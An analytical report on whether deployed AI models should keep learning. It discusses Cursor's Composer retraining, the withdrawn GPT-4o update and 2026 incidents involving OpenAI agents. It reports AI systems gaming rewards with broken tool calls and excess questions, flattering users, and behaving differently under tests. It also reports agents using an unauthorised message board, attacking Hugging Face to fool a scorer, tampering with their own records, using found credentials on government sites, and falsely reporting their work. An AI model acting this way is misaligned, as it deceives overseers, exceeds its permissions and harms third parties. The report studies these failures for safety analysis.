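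An open agent such as OpenClaw, which people can run themselves, has no single developer who controls every change. Its owner decides what it may store and whether anyone retests it after it changes. An owner could even update its weights with OpenClaw-RL, a system from Wang and colleagues.

### Retraining Composer every five hours

Composer is the coding model that Cursor trains for its own editor. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built this version from the open model Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pretraining on code-heavy data and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning.

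In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that takes place after release. Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person giving the instructions. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person. One cycle works like this:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
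2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one for customers.

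The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less. The gains are modest, and the first two measures track much the same reactions that the training tries to improve.

The speed is partly a requirement of the training method. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, explain this for Cursor Tab, the code-completion system on which Cursor first tried the approach. Training maximises

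J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

where s is the situation in the user's code, a is the suggestion, and R is the reward for it. The method can estimate how to improve the weights only from suggestions that the current weights produced. After each update the earlier data is stale, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and goes through a cycle in 1.5 to 2 hours. The training led it to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. As Behdin and colleagues write it, the objective also has no penalty for moving away from an earlier model.

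Composer's tests partly preserve the boundary, since every version that customers use has passed a fixed set of checks. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor say the checks are meant to ensure that an update isn't worse than the previous version, but such checks can miss a slow decline. A release every five hours would mean about 34 releases a week. If the tests could detect only drops of at least one percentage point, and each release made Composer 0.1 points less likely to report a failure honestly, all 34 would pass and the total drop would be 3.4 points. Comparing each release with the same old version would reveal the decline if one of the test suites measured honesty. The post names only one suite, CursorBench.

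Cursor also has little commercial reason to preserve the model's behaviour outside its product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano endorses using every bit of the model's weights for software engineering inside Cursor. Training with that aim could easily weaken restraints that rarely matter in ordinary coding.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

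Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that appeared during training on live use. In one, Composer learned to produce a broken tool call, such as an invalid command, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided the penalty for a failed task.

With invented numbers, suppose that work the user accepts earns 1 and work the user rejects earns −1. On a task where Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns on average

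0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call brought neither reward nor penalty, so making one was the better choice whenever the chance of success was below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward is based on edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is vague, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the function.

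According to the post, Composer "figured out" that a broken call would spare it a bad reward. Ordinary reinforcement would produce the same behavior without that reasoning. Both hacks are therefore clear cases where live reward shaped a product's behavior, but they don't show that Composer was seeking reward. Showing that would require a test like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on o3.

The questions also resemble value drift. Interactions with customers changed how Composer balanced attempting a task against avoiding blame, contrary to its developer's wishes. The change was in the shared weights, so it affected people whose own feedback had not contributed to it. No customer could have removed it by deleting a note, and Cursor had to change the reward function and keep training.

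Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want working code and will object. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. This is true, but both hacks appeared because the reward didn't capture what users want. Cursor also caught the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate, and the post doesn't credit user complaints.

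Users would not notice some faults soon enough for their complaints to inform training. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months, and an edit that contains one can count as a success in every later training cycle. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback because users will judge a finished result, though they could still miss a flaw in it.

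Simulated training has the same problem in other forms. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

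### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Users can also reward a fault because they like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A fuller account followed a few days later. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

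A new signal can do this even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

R = r_primary + w · r_thumbs

where w is the weight on users' votes. With invented scores, an honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.2 − 0.4w. When w is 0.25 its lead has halved, and when w is above 0.5 training favours flattery, although the primary signal still prefers the honest answer by as much as before.

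OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem in testing. Its usual evaluations found nothing wrong, but none of them tested for sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI told expert testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy, and some said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, whose approval persuaded the company to release it.

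That trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judged it by thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly relied on the same signal that had caused the problem. If people enjoy flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial. Cursor's live comparisons have the same weakness, though a developer who has to run the code can judge its quality better than someone can judge an opinion of their own business plan.

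OpenAI withdrew the update after three days (The Decoder, *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*). By 29 April it had restored the earlier version for free users, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI could do this quickly because it updated the model in distinct steps. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If the model had changed after every conversation, OpenAI would have had to choose which earlier version to restore, and could have restored it only if it had saved a copy.

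OpenAI collected the votes, trained a new version and released it, so the episode doesn't show that ChatGPT was learning while people used it. It also shows that the value of a fixed boundary between training and release depends on the tests run before release.

| Product | What changes | How often | On what signal | Do users share the change? | Does anyone test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
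| ChatGPT memory (2026) | A written profile | Automatically, in the background | The user's chats and corrections | No | OpenAI tests the memory system, but can't test every future profile |
| Skills in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Instructions and scripts | Whenever someone edits them | The editor's judgement | Only if they use the same folder | That depends on who writes them |
| OpenClaw-type agent with OpenClaw-RL | Weights | During use | A judge model's reading of the user's next message | Only if they share one model | That is up to whoever runs it |
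| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (to spring 2025) | Weights | Five major updates in about a year | Several reward signals, including users' votes | Yes | Yes, with evaluations, expert testers and a small user trial |
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Users' reactions to suggestions | Yes | Unclear |
| Composer (March 2026) | Weights | As often as every five hours | Users' responses, including to edits | Yes | Yes, with automatic test suites |

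### Whether deployed agents should keep learning

The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It might learn ways to exploit software from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees it. Its refusals might weaken too. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less. A criminal who gets what he asked for is also satisfied, so satisfaction alone can't teach the model which users it should have refused.

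The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if CodeBot were tested all the time, it would learn from the tests. Evaluators could avoid this by copying the current weights and testing the copy with learning switched off, but they would have to finish before the original became too different from the copy.

The essay also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, a separation between parts that learn and parts that implement safety, and a limit on how far a model may drift before someone has to retest it. A useful limit would have to measure drift separately on the requests that matter most, because an average over all requests can make a large change look negligible. For example, a model that always does something its tested version did once in 1,000 attempts has a divergence from that version of about 6.9 on that kind of request. If only one request in 10,000 is of that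 kind, the divergence averaged over all requests is about 0.0007.

Another proposal is to check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This could give earlier warning than behavioural tests, but according to the essay, methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are immature.

Behdin and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent should never stop learning if it can't reach the best possible policy with its resources and still receives a reward that measures its performance. They give four reasons why a policy that was good at release gets worse. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The surroundings also change for other reasons, the people in charge adopt new goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw. Even a robot arm that repeats one movement has to keep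 learning because its joints wear out, though a program that plays perfect checkers can stop.

Their best commercial example is a system Lyft introduced in 2021 that matches drivers with passengers and keeps updating its estimates from the results. Lyft attributed more than $30 million a year in additional revenue to it. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before a global release, they alternated between the new system and the old one to compare their effects.

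Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. This is their answer to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They also cite a large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. That literature shows that many researchers want to make learning agents safe, but it doesn't show that learning agents are safer than fixed ones.

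A frozen language-model agent doesn't wear out, and its refusals don't weaken with age, but its knowledge does go out of date. It may recommend a library version in which somebody has since found a serious flaw, or fail to recognise a new kind of fraud. A developer can deal with much of this by letting the agent search for current information or by releasing a tested update. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and leave open whether learning in the context window could be enough.

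Behdin and colleagues dislike periodic retraining because people decide when and how it happens, which limits the agent to what people know. In the Oxford essay, that human decision is the protection, because it gives evaluators a chance to test the model and refuse its release. Both sides still want the system monitored as it learns. Behdin and colleagues want operators to monitor it constantly and keep a fallback policy ready, while the Oxford essay calls for regulators to be able to watch it in real time.

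Whether continual training is justified often depends on the reward signal. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument for it to deployments where a trustworthy reward exists. A completed ride is a fairly good measure of what a ride-sharing company and its passengers want. A thumbs-up was a poor measure of what ChatGPT's users needed, and training Composer revealed gaps even in signals tied to working code. By Behdin and colleagues' condition, the case for continual training is weakest for chatbots that learn from user approval.

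Another objection is practical. Goedecke argues that the hard part of continual learning is automating it, because training a model requires constant human intervention. Cursor's experience fits this, since its staff had to repair the reward function by hand at least once. Goedecke adds that customers would probably lose everything an agent had learned if they switched to a newer model, so they might keep the old one. A model with years of training could then stay in use after its developer had released a safer one.

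### What frontier developers have announced

No frontier model kept learning through weight updates after release when *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared, and in January 2026 the Oxford essay described such learning as still some way off at that scale. A handful of news and web searches up to early December 2026 found no frontier developer saying that it updates a released model's weights from live use. This is weak evidence that none does, because the searches were few and a company could do so without announcing it.

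Cursor is now close to being an exception. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and Cursor has since trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, the group's AI developer. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. The people who built the five-hour cycle therefore work alongside the developers of a much larger model. It is unclear whether the cycle still runs for Composer, and the May announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention training on live use.

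## Incident reports from 2026, read for the four features

The best-documented misconduct by language-model agents in 2026 took place in OpenAI's training runs and tests, not in products that were learning from customers. In July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had overstepped their instructions on government websites, and shelved a new model that had become more deceptive. These cases are informative about reward and planning but provide no evidence of value drift.

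### What an incident can establish

An incident report can show that a behaviour is possible outside a test designed to bring it out. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because people write reports about the runs that went badly. Suppose that one agent in 20,000 would start an unauthorised message board without any encouragement. In a batch of 40,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

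1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^40,000 ≈ 86%

If agents readily join in when another agent misbehaves, hundreds may end up misbehaving even though hardly any would have started on their own. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to one independent observation than to 700.

The public also learns of only some incidents. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

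Tracing an incident to its cause is harder still, because there is usually no comparison group that differed in only one part of its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour came from particular reinforcement-learning runs. The agreed scope of METR's own investigation of the July attack did not include that question or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

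### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, report the findings of their six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

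Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. On 8 July, some agents looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

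Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They started several large projects to fool the scorer. These projects led to the attack, because agents hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July they broke into the company's production systems.

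The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no scorer that reviewed transcripts, so the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags they already had.

### Pursuing the score or the task

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the scorer. Early accounts described it instead as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were trying to get solutions from Hugging Face's datasets to pass the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

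| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. When the labelling agents picked one main reason for each, they labelled about 60% of the attackers as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for the analysis and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

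A misread instruction can't explain the attack. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the investigators found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Simple habit is also an unlikely explanation, since the agents adapted their methods for days.

It is harder to tell whether the agents were pursuing the score or pursuing the task by any means. An agent that wanted only the flag already had it and lacked only the scorer's approval. This makes the case better evidence of reward-seeking than GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, where getting the answer also meant passing the test. However, the instructions had said that other approaches would fail, so an agent might have treated passing as part of the task. In the controlled experiments on o3, researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, whereas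 the agents on the board largely shared one belief.

Some agents also risked their own scores by running experiments that could ruin their attempts, in order to send other agents information about the scorer. Many of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to lose, but at least one gave up a very large remaining budget after others pressed it to. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help. The helpfulness could have come from training in teamwork or from imitation of people, and we can't tell which from this incident.

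OpenAI's review of its training records is the strongest evidence that reward contributed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent was rewarded after giving itself administrator powers to complete a task that its normal tools didn't allow. Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. OpenAI examined one run for probing of off-limits infrastructure, and that became more common too.

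This supports a grade of at least "partial" for explicit reward. It isn't enough for "present", because OpenAI reports no comparison with copies saved before reinforcement learning, or with a model trained on the same tasks without the faulty rewards. A more capable model might also cheat more often just because it finds more ways to do it.

The agents retained some human norms, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, mostly in small tests. They said they were trying to fool the automated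 scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

### Planning by individuals and by the group

Several decisions depended on predicted results. One agent considered tampering with the scoring process but gave up the idea because it estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its submission. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the programs that the agents had to exploit, and sent others to check. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This resembles the test proposed for Tally, where only the prediction changes, but in the real incident other things were changing too.

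Other decisions involved little foresight. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something useful. Some took on a role in the work without much thought about whether it would benefit their own task. These observations fit a "partial" grade for planning.

The length and complexity of the attack are poor evidence of how far ahead any single agent planned, because a group can carry on a project for days even if each member looks only a few steps ahead. The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and handed over their notes when their budgets ran low. Together they achieved things that the investigators doubt one long-running agent could have.

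### Fixed weights and a shared message board

OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations. Developers don't normally update a model's weights during an evaluation, so the weights were probably fixed, although the technical report does not confirm this. The agents influenced one another through text and files as they ran. For example, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and others copied the idea. Around the time of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

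The board worked as a shared memory that nobody had authorised. The system that began the evaluation on 7 July with no messages was different from the one running four days later, even if every weight was the same. A partial loss of the boundary would look like this in deployment, but these agents were still being tested.

Agents had already used the internal service as a message board in May and June. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service after a security problem, erasing the old messages. New agents started running the next evening, and within a day some of them were leaving messages again, so deleting the text had not removed the tendency to leave messages. OpenAI found that earlier training runs had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and that the research model had trained while the first board existed. At least part of the tendency was therefore probably in the weights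 before the July evaluation began.

Files could also outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service. This is close to how Mallen argued values might spread between copies, through shared memory. But the examples mostly involve techniques, assignments and ways of coordinating, which an agent can pick up without adopting a new aim.

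The board may have weakened some agents' restraint, since agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. But many were trying to cheat before they found the board, and any effect held only in an agent's context would have ended with its run. Researchers could measure the board's effect by giving identical agents the same impossible tasks with and without it.

### Government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways during training and evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research, with agents looking up public information to answer questions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents went beyond their instructions by taking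 freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online.

In another case, agents used developer credentials they had found to collect public data. Condon links this to the Department of Education, while Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* links it to the Census Bureau. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which had not confirmed this.

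Transluce said that the agents were often trying to answer ordinary questions and that some began probing for vulnerabilities when normal methods failed. Pursuing the task by any means is enough to explain this. The agents may also have been trying to please a grader, since training and evaluation runs usually have one, but the published accounts don't describe any reasoning about a grader. The behaviour also doesn't require much planning, because an agent can react to each failed attempt by trying something more intrusive.

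Some of these agents were in training, so their actions could have changed their weights. If an agent got a correct answer by bypassing a restriction, the reward could have strengthened that behaviour, as it did in the runs OpenAI examined after the July attack. This learning would still have happened before release, under a reward that OpenAI had set.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also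 become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

GPT-6.1 Astra had the opposite fault to Cursor's Composer, which asked too many questions. A reward for finishing tasks, with too little credit for stopping to ask, could produce this behaviour, but OpenAI had not identified the cause when it cancelled the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This plan suggests that OpenAI thinks later training can fix the problem, but it doesn't suggest that later training caused it.

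The press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, but there are published rates for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested alongside other models on the same simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected the results.

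After the July attack, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which agents used the scaffold and instructions from its coding product. Their tendency to compromise off-limits infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The July behaviour therefore depended heavily on the scaffold and instructions as well as on the weights.

### Whether learning after deployment played a part

| Case | Where the agents were running | What could change while they ran | Role of learning after deployment |
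|---|---|---|---|
| First message board, May to July | Training and evaluation | Weights in the training runs, and shared text | None reported |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | Shared text and files, with weights probably fixed | None reported |
| US government websites | Training and evaluation | Weights in the training runs | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before release | No change reported | None, since OpenAI never released it |

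Agents can therefore cheat, deceive and exceed their authority without continual learning. Keeping a model's weights fixed after release removes one source of change, but the model may already have learned this behavior in training. None of the cases is evidence for or against value drift, because the agents had no period of deployment in which their values could have drifted.

A future incident could provide such evidence if the developer had saved a copy of the agent at release, including its memory and tools. Investigators could then give the saved and current versions the same choice. If only the current version misbehaved, something it had acquired since release would be responsible, and they could restore its notes and weights separately to find out which of them caused the misbehavior.
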